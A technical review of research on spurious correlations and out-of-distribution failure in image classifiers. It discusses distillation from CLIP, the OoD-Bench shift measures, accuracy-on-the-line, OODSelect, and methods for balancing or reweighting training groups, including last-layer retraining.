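Their evidence from deep networks is less direct. They added a red border to CIFAR-10 pictures of every class and visualised the features that a ResNet learned from them. The colours in these visualisations differed noticeably from those of a network trained without the border, so the ResNet had probably encoded the red, but this does not establish that the border would cause errors. They also found that units in trained networks respond strongly to only a few classes, as the theory requires, although in the vision transformer this was already true before training.

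### Copying a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better representations would solve the problem by giving networks good ones to copy. The teachers were mostly versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web and that works unusually well when the data changes. Each student had its teacher's architecture but started from random weights. Using only the benchmark's training images, the researchers trained each student to reproduce the list of numbers with which its teacher represented each image. They then froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on each one's representations.

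The experiments covered six pretrained models and eight datasets, five of which are alternative test sets for ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for the wildlife photographs, where it shows the macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally. The ImageNet rows show averages over the five test sets.

| Data | Architecture | In-distribution: teacher / student | OOD: teacher / student |
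|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.4 / 69.9 | 39.4 / 31.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 72.3 / 72.3 | 45.3 / 35.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 / 76.3 | 51.5 / 41.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 60.6 / 48.3 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 79.4 / 73.6 | 57.6 / 37.1 |
| Tissue samples | Vision transformer | 98.2 / 98.3 | 92.9 / 89.8 |
| Wildlife | ResNet-50 | 49.3 / 32.3 | 32.5 / 13.8 |
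| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 87.0 / 77.9 | 82.6 / 64.8 |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that the students matched their teachers in-distribution holds for the four ResNets on ImageNet and for the tissue samples. In the other three rows, the student was clearly worse in-distribution too, so its out-of-distribution score partly reflects how poorly it copied the teacher. The ImageNet ResNets provide the best evidence because their students came within 0.6 points of the teachers in-distribution but fell 8 to 12 points short out of distribution.

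The researchers also compared each model with ordinary networks of the same in-distribution accuracy, and called its OOD advantage over them effective robustness. On the ImageNet tests, the students closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers. (This yardstick relies on a steady relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes in many cases to the pooling of dissimilar test examples.)

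#### Whether correlations could explain the gap

Zhang and colleagues concede that the teacher's representations may contain spurious correlations. But they argue that a student that copies those representations should suffer from the same correlations, so these can't explain why the student does so much worse than the teacher.

This argument leaves out correlations in the student's training images. Suppose a teacher represents the animal and the ground by two separate numbers, and the student trains only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. The student can then reproduce the teacher's "animal" number perfectly by using the ground. A student that does this computes the number differently from the teacher and will fail on a cow on sand. ImageNet's correlations are weaker than this, but the same thing could happen to a lesser degree. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out spurious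 correlations as a cause of the gap.

The teachers had also seen a much wider range of pictures. Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that CLIP had an advantage because its training data included pictures like those in the tests. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who removed such pictures from the training data and found that CLIP kept a large part of its robustness. But CLIP lost some robustness, and the remaining data would still have been far more varied than ImageNet.

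The results on the separate test sets suggest that variety in the training images matters. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs similar to the originals, the students of the four ResNets were only 0.6 to 1.6 points behind their teachers. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, they were 13 to 19 points behind. The students had trained almost entirely on photographs, so they had little chance to learn how their teachers represent images such as cartoons.

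The student's copying errors may therefore be much larger on the new images than on the old ones, and equal accuracy on ImageNet can't rule this out. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a related effect in a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. Training separated these digits clearly in the space of the network's gradients, but 5 to 9 stayed entangled. In a kernel view of training, unfamiliar inputs like these get only weak or ambiguous corrections from the training examples. A useful follow-up to the distillation experiment would measure the distance between the student's and the teacher's representations on each test set, and repeat the copying with unlabelled cartoons and sketches added. If the gap closed, lack of variety would be a better explanation than contamination. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

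Zhang and colleagues suspect that broad pretraining helps because it leads a network to represent distractors separately, without removing them. They tested this on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and held out the sketches for the OOD test. A linear classifier identified a picture's style from the representations of two CLIP models with error rates of 0.06% and 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for an ordinary ResNet. The CLIP models also recognised the objects in the sketches more accurately, at 91.6% and 85.7% compared with 76.5% for the ResNet. Three models are too few to establish the conjecture, but the result is evidence that a network can be robust to a distractor that it represents very clearly.

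## How much of the failure on natural data spurious correlations explain

To measure directly how much failure on natural data comes from spurious correlations, researchers would have to neutralise the distractors in the test data and see how much of the lost accuracy returns. Beery and colleagues came close when they cropped wildlife pictures to the animal. This narrowed the gap in error rate between new and familiar sites from 22 percentage points to 12, which suggests that the background accounted for a little under half of the gap. But the ratio of the two error rates rose from 2.2 to 2.5, so by that measure cropping did not help. Cropping also makes the animal larger and easier to find, so some of the narrowing may have nothing to do with spurious correlations.

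Usually nobody knows which distractors to remove, so most of the evidence is less direct.

### Two kinds of shift

In a *correlation shift*, the relation between distractor and label changes, as when cows move from grass to sand and camels do the reverse. In a *diversity shift*, the test data contain feature values that never occurred in training, such as snow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define a measure of each. Let p(z) be the probability of distractor value z in training and q(z) its probability at test. If S contains the values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T those that occur in both, then

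- diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over S
- correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over T and over the labels y.

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. In the cow and camel table, reversing the training proportions at test gives a correlation shift of 0.8 and no diversity shift. More generally, when the classes and the two backgrounds are equally common, the correlation shift is half the difference between ρ in training and ρ at test. Moving 30% of the test animals to snow adds a diversity shift of 0.15, and moving all of them raises it to 1.

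Real images don't come with a list of distractor values. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell training examples from test examples, estimate how its features are distributed in each set, and apply the formulas to those features. On Colored MNIST the method behaved as it should. The estimated correlation shift was zero when colour and digit had the same relation in both sets, and rose to 0.67 as the test relation moved towards the opposite. These are their estimates for other datasets:

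| Dataset | What changes at test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue slides | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (selected pictures) | Relation of hair colour to gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (selected pictures) | Relation of object to setting | 0.11 | 0.24 |
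| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, similar to the originals | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Correlations seem at first to matter little on natural data. The first three datasets have no measurable correlation shift, while researchers chose the CelebA and NICO pictures specifically to create one.

However, the definitions imply that the two measures can't add up to more than 1, so a diversity shift of 0.92 leaves at most 0.08 for correlation shift. Each camera in Terra Incognita has its own fixed background, so a network can tell the sites apart in almost every picture and hardly any feature values count as shared. The relation between darkness and species could therefore reverse completely without affecting the estimate. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. The figure for Camelyon17 has an error of ±0.80 and exceeds the theoretical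 maximum, and ImageNet-R should have a large diversity shift, since ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not indicate how hard it is to generalise.

The results show that the distinction matters for choosing a method. None of the 15 specialised training methods tested consistently beat ERM on both kinds of dataset. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues) scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 29.9%, but 85.4% on CelebA, where ERM scored 87.2%.

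The distinction is still in use, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), but the terms vary. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) also uses "spurious correlation" for cases where a network trained only on people with black hair does worse on people with grey hair. Under this broader definition, spurious correlations would explain a much larger share of failure.

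#### Creating the shifts on purpose

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods under controlled shifts and trained more than 85,000 networks. They used four simple image datasets, Camelyon17 and a collection of wildlife pictures. In each they chose one attribute as the label and another as the distractor, and tested on data in which all combinations were equally common. The training data had one of three defects:

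- *Spurious correlation:* label and distractor went together, except in a small number of examples.
- *Low-data drift:* some distractor values were rare.
- *Unseen data shift:* some distractor values were missing, but at least two others were present.

The probability of a label and a distractor occurring together is p(label | distractor) × p(distractor). A spurious correlation changes the first factor, and the other two defects change the second.

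Augmentation with a learned image generator did best against spurious correlations, while pretraining on ImageNet did best against low-data drift and was among the best against unseen values. Results also depended on the choice of attributes. On one dataset, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the label was colour, but not to unseen colours when the label was shape. Wiles and colleagues set the strength of each shift, so we can't use their results to estimate how often each shift causes failure elsewhere.

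### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many networks' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. Networks that did better on one generally did better on the other, and the points lay close to a straight line when the axes were stretched near 0% and 100%. This pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for Camelyon17 and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

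Researchers have often concluded from this pattern that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They argue that if networks improved in-distribution by exploiting distractors, the networks with the highest in-distribution accuracy should do worst when the distractors stop being reliable.

But the argument works only if networks differ in how much they rely on distractors. Suppose that every network classifies a fifth of the pictures by their background, getting all of them right in-distribution and all of them wrong out of distribution. On the remaining pictures, each network has its own accuracy a, which is the same in both tests. Its overall accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.8a in-distribution and 0.8a out of distribution. The points lie on a straight line, even though distractors lower every network's accuracy by 20 percentage points out of distribution.

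The pattern also has exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found several natural datasets where better in-distribution accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a related problem with methods that predict a network's OOD accuracy without labels. These methods failed on datasets whose groups came from a strong correlation between label and distractor, but did reasonably well on groups without one.

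### OODSelect

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) adds the objection that a rising line can come from pooling different kinds of test example. Suppose one network scores 60% on a quarter of the test pictures and 70% on the rest, while a second scores 50% and 85%. The second network scores higher overall, 76% to 68%, even though it does worse on a quarter of the pictures.

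Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such subsets with a procedure called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same data, and record which test examples each one gets right.
2. Fix the number of test examples to select.
3. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until accuracy on the selected examples has the most negative correlation possible with in-distribution accuracy.
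4. Check the correlation on networks that played no part in the selection.

Without the last step, the procedure could find a subset that reversed the ranking by chance, because it has thousands of examples to choose from. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the correlation for an equal number of the examples that networks misclassified most often.

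| Test data | Size of subset | All test examples | Selected subset | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.92 |
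| Terra Incognita | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

Three of these datasets had an estimated correlation shift of zero in *OoD-Bench*, so either that measure misses something or the reversals have another cause.

The pictures selected from Terra Incognita include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out include centred bobcats in daylight. The researchers also asked language and vision models what set the selected images apart. The answers included frost and motion blur but were inconsistent.

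#### Checking for hard or mislabelled examples

The positive correlation held in random subsets and, in most cases, in the examples furthest from the training data as measured with CLIP, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to reverse the ranking. The reversal on chest X-rays persisted, though it was weaker, when the networks used for testing had a different type of architecture from those used for selection.

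The comparison with the hardest examples is less conclusive. On the X-rays and the comments, the selected subset behaves quite differently from an equally large set of hard examples, but on VLCS and Terra Incognita the difference is within the margin of error. For many smaller subsets, the hardest examples had a correlation of exactly zero, probably because every network got all of them wrong, leaving no differences in accuracy to correlate.

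A reversed ranking does not prove that there is a spurious correlation, because mislabelled examples can reverse the ranking by themselves. In a yes-or-no task, a network that is right 90% of the time agrees with a wrong label 10% of the time, while a network that is right 80% of the time agrees with it 20% of the time. The hardest 7,500 X-rays had a correlation of −0.44, as one would expect if many of them were mislabelled. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, also found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative.

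The sizes of the subsets don't measure the damage either. If better networks do worse on 1,000 pictures and every network gets another 9,000 right, the correlation for all 10,000 is about as negative as for the 1,000, although the differences in accuracy are only a tenth as large. The procedure can therefore enlarge a subset with examples on which the networks hardly differ. For PACS and hospital 5, the reversal also depends on how it is measured. The correlation between the networks' ranks was positive on the selected subset (0.35 and 0.28), so a few networks with extreme accuracies may be responsible for the negative correlation.

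OODSelect shows that a rising line does not rule out harmful correlations. The stronger claim, that the line is usually an artefact of pooling, needs more support. The preprint's abstract says this is "often" the case, but the conference version says only that it "can be".

Accuracy may also drop because natural OOD test sets contain more ambiguous images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how easily networks confuse it with other classes, and attributes a major part of the drop to a larger share of confusing images. This explanation overlaps with spurious correlations, because a network can confuse an image with another class when its background usually appears with that class, as the sea does with ships.

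### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

The best-known applied case is in medical imaging. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues as evidence that chest X-ray classifiers used physical features of the scanner, which did not carry over to new hospitals.

The scanner used for an X-ray can predict disease because some hospitals treat more ill patients than others. Suppose half the training X-rays come from a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, and half from one where 5% are. The correlation between hospital and illness is then about 0.33, and a network can improve its guesses by recognising the hospital. At a third hospital this correlation no longer holds, but the scanner is also new to the network, so the correlation and the images shift at the same time.

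The X-ray experiment in the OODSelect study is a more recent and much larger test. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 networks on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The selected subset contained almost the same share of normal X-rays as the full test set (39% against 38%), so a change in the frequency of disease can't explain the reversal. However, the subset differed significantly in patients' sex and race, and in how often medical devices appeared in the images. Networks with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area.

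This is good evidence that average accuracy can hide failures at a new site, but it does not identify the cause. The collections also differ in their annotation guidelines. A network that learned the training hospitals' conventions well could score lower at the new hospital because it follows them, even if its predictions did not depend on the scanner. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding the scanner's marks and having the same doctors relabel images from every site.

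### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that a method that reduced the effect of spurious correlations on one dataset often didn't do so on others. This suggests that spurious correlations aren't a single problem. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different settings, and results on the two datasets were negatively correlated. Even the results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. When Bell and colleagues ran methods themselves, the best one on Waterbirds was different from the best in the published results.

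They propose three tests for a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and its results should agree most with those from benchmarks that pose a similar problem. ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, failed only the third.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the correlation:

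K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ERM model)].

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups, which penalises reliance on the distractor. A high K means that reweighting makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable.

K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for a chest X-ray dataset, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The correlation seems to be a major obstacle in the first three but not in NICO++, which may be why different methods perform best on NICO++. When Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA, K rose. But CelebA has a higher K than Waterbirds despite its much lower ρ. Another limitation is that K will be low whenever reweighting fails to repair the damage, whatever the cause.

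*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests another reason for the disagreement. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the distractor is simple and its relation to the label changes sharply, which suits methods that use group labels or compare simple statistics across training sets. Shifts between natural domains can be subtler and involve many features at once. Delzer and Bender compare methods on both synthetic and real data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

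A success on Waterbirds is therefore evidence about datasets with a similar distractor, and says little about OOD failure in general.

### What pretraining changes

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on one fairly narrow dataset. Pretraining on other images sometimes helps. Wiles and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining greatly improved results on the four simple datasets, but not always on tissue slides or wildlife photographs.

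Pretraining without labels may help for a different reason, since a network can't associate a distractor with a label it isn't given. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) tested this by choosing subsets of tissue slides and satellite images in which the correlation between label and source was 0, 0.5 or 1. Ordinary supervised networks lost OOD accuracy as the shift became more extreme. Networks that learned their features without labels were less sensitive to the shift, and self-supervised networks did best when it was most extreme.

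Salaudeen and colleagues also gave their selected subsets to vision-language models, which were pretrained on far more varied data from the web and had no further training on these tasks. The reversal disappeared, and the correlation between the two accuracies ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. The researchers warn against concluding that these models are robust. They selected the subsets to expose correlations in one particular training set, and the vision-language models may never have been trained on it. Alternatively, the models may have been trained on all the images, including the test images, in which case nothing in the experiment was OOD for them.

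The same uncertainty affects older benchmarks. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with added blur, compression and other defects. Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* that most of these defects are already common in images from the web, so a web-trained model that handles them well is not extrapolating. Without a record of the training data, nobody can calculate ρ or the diversity shift for such a model. If it fails on a picture of a cow at the beach, the training data may have contained very few such pictures, or it may have contained thousands and the model relied on the background anyway.

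## Subsampling and reweighting the training data

For a dataset like Waterbirds, ρ can be calculated from the four group sizes alone, and anyone who knows those sizes can also change them. If the correlation causes the errors on minority groups, balancing the training data should prevent those errors, and it often does. But methods that produce the same ρ can leave very different sets of images, so their results differ too.

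### Balancing classes and balancing groups

*Class balancing* gives every label the same influence on training. *Group balancing* gives every combination of label and distractor the same influence. There are three ways to do either:

- Subsampling discards examples at random until every class or group is as small as the smallest one.
- Repeated sampling keeps all the examples but draws those from small groups more often.
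- Loss weighting also keeps all the examples, and multiplies the loss on those from small groups by a larger factor.

With loss weighting by group, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the training set that belongs to the same group as example i. Repeated sampling has the same effect on average. These are the Waterbirds training set and its two subsampled versions:

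| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Total | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 | 0.87 |
| Equal classes | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 | 2,226 | 0.90 |
| Equal groups | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 224 | 0 |

Class balancing has the advantage of not needing background labels, but on Waterbirds it discards 128 of the 184 landbirds on water and slightly raises ρ. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that it harmed performance on this dataset for that reason. Group balancing removes the correlation but keeps less than 5% of the pictures.

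Loss weighting seems to give the same benefit as subsampling while keeping all 4,795 pictures in the training set. A picture of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land, and the weighted correlation between bird type and background is zero.

### Why weights can fade

The trouble is that a large network can fit every training picture, and a weight multiplies a loss that is already close to zero. With the loss e^(−margin), a weight of 62 is the same as a shift in the margin:

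62 × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − 4.1)).

Early in training, when margins are near zero, a shift of 4.1 matters a lot. But margins keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, so a fixed shift matters less and less. In the limit, a linear classifier reaches the same max-margin solution with or without weights, just as it does with duplicates. Weights can therefore correct statistical skew but not geometric skew.

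Training approaches the max-margin solution very slowly, so weights may still help in practice, especially if training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the margins small. Unlike weighting, discarding pictures changes the max-margin solution, because it removes some of the conditions the solution must meet.

### Larger networks and small groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how well reweighting works as networks grow. They trained ResNets of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, weighting the training examples to balance the groups. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wider networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average test error, but their error on the worst test group rose above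 60%.

The Waterbirds experiments used a simpler classifier, logistic regression on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit all the training pictures had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

Subsampling reversed the trend. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures until the groups were equal, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data:

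| CelebA model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small, all the data, weighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, subsampled | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Their explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires the network to memorise fewer examples. A network that uses the distractor has to memorise the minority groups. A network that uses the discriminant has to memorise the pictures in which the discriminant is hard to make out, and those occur in every group. Suppose that is true of 16% of pictures, as an illustration, and apply it to the Waterbirds counts:

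| Training set | To memorise when using the background | To memorise when using the bird |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 pictures | 240 | About 760 |
| 224 pictures in equal groups | 112 | About 36 |

Using the background is cheaper in the full dataset, and using the bird is cheaper in the balanced one. Weights change neither row.

In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. Replacing the spurious feature with noise or making the groups equal in size removed the harm from extra model size. A similar result has been proved for linear classifiers. If majority examples outnumber minority ones by at least 2,000 to 1 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a max-margin classifier with enough noise features misclassifies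 at least two thirds of the worst group. In a comparable case without noise features, a reweighted classifier provably misclassifies less than a quarter of the worst group.

#### A theorem in favour of discarding

The memorisation explanation applies only when the discriminant is noisy. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data can also help for a different reason. When the features have heavy enough tails, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier.

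Suppose the chance that an animal lies more than x beyond the centre of its group is e^(−x). The most extreme of n animals then lies about ln n beyond the centre, so a group of 450 reaches ln 9 ≈ 2.2 further than a group of 50. A max-margin boundary runs halfway between the edges of the two groups, which puts it 1.1 closer to the small group than it would be with equal groups and triples the small group's error. The boundary therefore moves towards the camels on grass, where cows are the large group, and towards the cows on sand, where camels are. A straight boundary can shift in opposite directions on the two grounds only by tilting, which makes the classification depend on the ground.

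When the groups are equal in size, their edges are equally far out on average and the tilt disappears. But the boundary is now closer to the originally larger groups, whose error triples in this example, though from a much lower level.

#### Simple balancing against specialised methods

By 2021 researchers had proposed many specialised training methods to improve accuracy on minority groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared leading methods with subsampling and reweighting of classes and groups. The simple methods matched the state of the art, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. The result raises doubts about the benchmarks as well as the methods, because researchers can't learn much about a method meant to do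 more than equalise group sizes by testing it on a dataset where unequal group sizes are the main obstacle.

### Discarding a whole group

Group balancing requires at least some pictures in every group. If there are no camels on grass, cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues tried another way of discarding data that works in this case. Their training sets from CelebA had no blond men, and they compared partial exposure with a version in which one of the three remaining groups was missing too:

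| Task | Group left out | Accuracy on blond men with that group | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | Blond women | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Blond or not | Men who aren't blond | 49.8% | 68.2% |

Leaving out the group turns partial exposure into zero shot, because the first training set then has no blond people and the second has no male people. The margins of error don't overlap in either task. The networks were small ResNets with 10 layers and a width of 2.

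Leaving out a whole group differs from lowering ρ because it makes the distractor constant, so the network can't associate either value with a label. Suppose the researchers had kept a few of the men in the second task, so that men made up 5% of the people without blond hair. By the formula for an empty group, ρ would fall from 0.58 to √(0.05/1.95) = 0.16. But every man in the training set would still lack blond hair, so being male would predict the label perfectly. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a network could learn a perfectly predictive pattern from a few pictures. Removing the last few members of a group may therefore matter more than removing most of the rest, although Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test this directly.

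#### What it costs

The network now has to extrapolate to two groups instead of one. In the hair-colour task, the group removed from training, men without blond hair, makes up 41% of CelebA's training pictures. The blond men who benefit make up less than 1%. The standard test set has 180 blond men and 7,535 men without blond hair. An improvement of 18.4 points on the blond men is about 33 more correct answers, so a drop of only 0.44 points on the other men would cancel it. In the gender task, a drop of 1.1 points on the 2,480 blond women would cancel the gain.

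The comparison also makes discarding look more effective than it would be in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues kept the training set the same size by replacing the pictures they left out with pictures from another group. Deleting a group without replacing it leaves less data to train on.

For real CelebA, which has 1,387 blond men, group balancing looks like the better choice. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on subsampled data reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group, although it was also much wider. Leaving out a neighbouring group makes the most sense when the group of interest has no examples.

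### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling the whole training set discards images that could help a network learn good features. Last-layer retraining avoids this by first training the network on all the data with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Researchers then freeze every layer but the last, which they replace and train on a held-out set. In the original method, this set contained equal numbers of images from each group.

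Two of Hill's collaborators had earlier reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a free lunch. To explain this result, Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that ERM squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, which the majority group dominates. The features of held-out pictures would not be squeezed in this way, so a new last layer trained on them could find a fairer max-margin boundary.

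The evidence went against it. On four datasets, the features didn't collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, while keeping the amount of data constant. If q is the size of a minority group relative to the majority group in its class, two classes of equal size have

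ρ = (1 − q)/(1 + q).

They varied q from 0.05 to 1, which lowers ρ from 0.90 to 0. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of an ERM network trained on data with the same balance. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments (a set of online comments), and between 0.7 and 0.8 on CelebA and MultiNLI.

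The apparent gain from retraining was therefore mostly due to hidden balancing. For Waterbirds, the earlier work took its held-out pictures from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and water. For CelebA and CivilComments, it compared retraining with an ERM network that repeated sampling had made worse. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9. ERM networks do worst on minority groups, so this weighting approximately balances the groups without group labels.

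#### The choice of method matters

The three ways of balancing groups can produce very different results. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups while training the whole network, repeated sampling and loss weighting made worst-group accuracy fall sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and loss weighting did the same on MultiNLI. Subsampling avoided these drops. This is consistent with the fading-weights explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish that cause.

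Retraining the last layer with class balancing brought CelebA networks harmed by loss weighting back to the level of the best class-balanced ERM network, so the first stage had evidently not ruined their features. But with group balancing on CelebA, subsampling in the second stage beat the other two methods, regardless of the first stage.

Equal groups were not always best either. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

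### When balance makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked how much a group benefits from a larger share of the training data. They trained a model on a random sample, then retrained its last layer on 11 equal-sized datasets in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did this for many attributes, such as age, sex and type of image, in chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits.

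Raising a subgroup's share of the training data from none to all increased accuracy on that subgroup by between 0 and 0.14. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not its last layer had trained on any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. The usual reasons for adding data from a group didn't predict which groups would benefit, and groups that were rare, had poor initial accuracy or had imbalanced classes often gained nothing.

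What did predict it was how differently the model represented the subgroups. Alloula and colleagues measured this by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups of the same class have identical distributions of features and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε, then for any two last layers on the same features,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

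With ε = 0.05 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.11, because a last layer can't treat two groups differently if it receives nearly the same features from both.

In two large radiology models, features differed more between image types than between age, ethnicity or gender groups. As predicted, balancing the data by view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The evidence that this separation is the cause is weaker, because a penalty that reduced the distance between groups by about 13% only lowered an already small slope from 0.01 to 0.00.

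These experiments mainly vary how common a subgroup is, not how strongly it correlates with a label. They are therefore more useful for deciding whether a hospital should collect more side-view X-rays than for deciding whether it should remove a correlation between view and disease from its training data.

### Spending a data budget

Someone who can afford 1,000 more labelled pictures has to decide which groups to collect them from. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving towards equal group sizes isn't always the fastest way to improve.

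They model the discriminant and the distractor as normally distributed features. A number m₁ measures how well the discriminant separates its two values, and m₂ does the same for the distractor. If the classes are equally common and the correlation is symmetric, the best linear classifier for the training data has a group accuracy of

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the relative weight on the distractor. The plus sign is for majority groups and the minus sign for minority groups. With equal groups τ is 0, so m₁ = m₂ = 2 gives Φ(√2) = 92.1%. Pan and colleagues computed the average accuracy over the four groups for 49³ = 117,649 different mixes, including unequal classes. The top tenth all scored at least 91.8%, so many unbalanced mixes are nearly as good as the balanced one.

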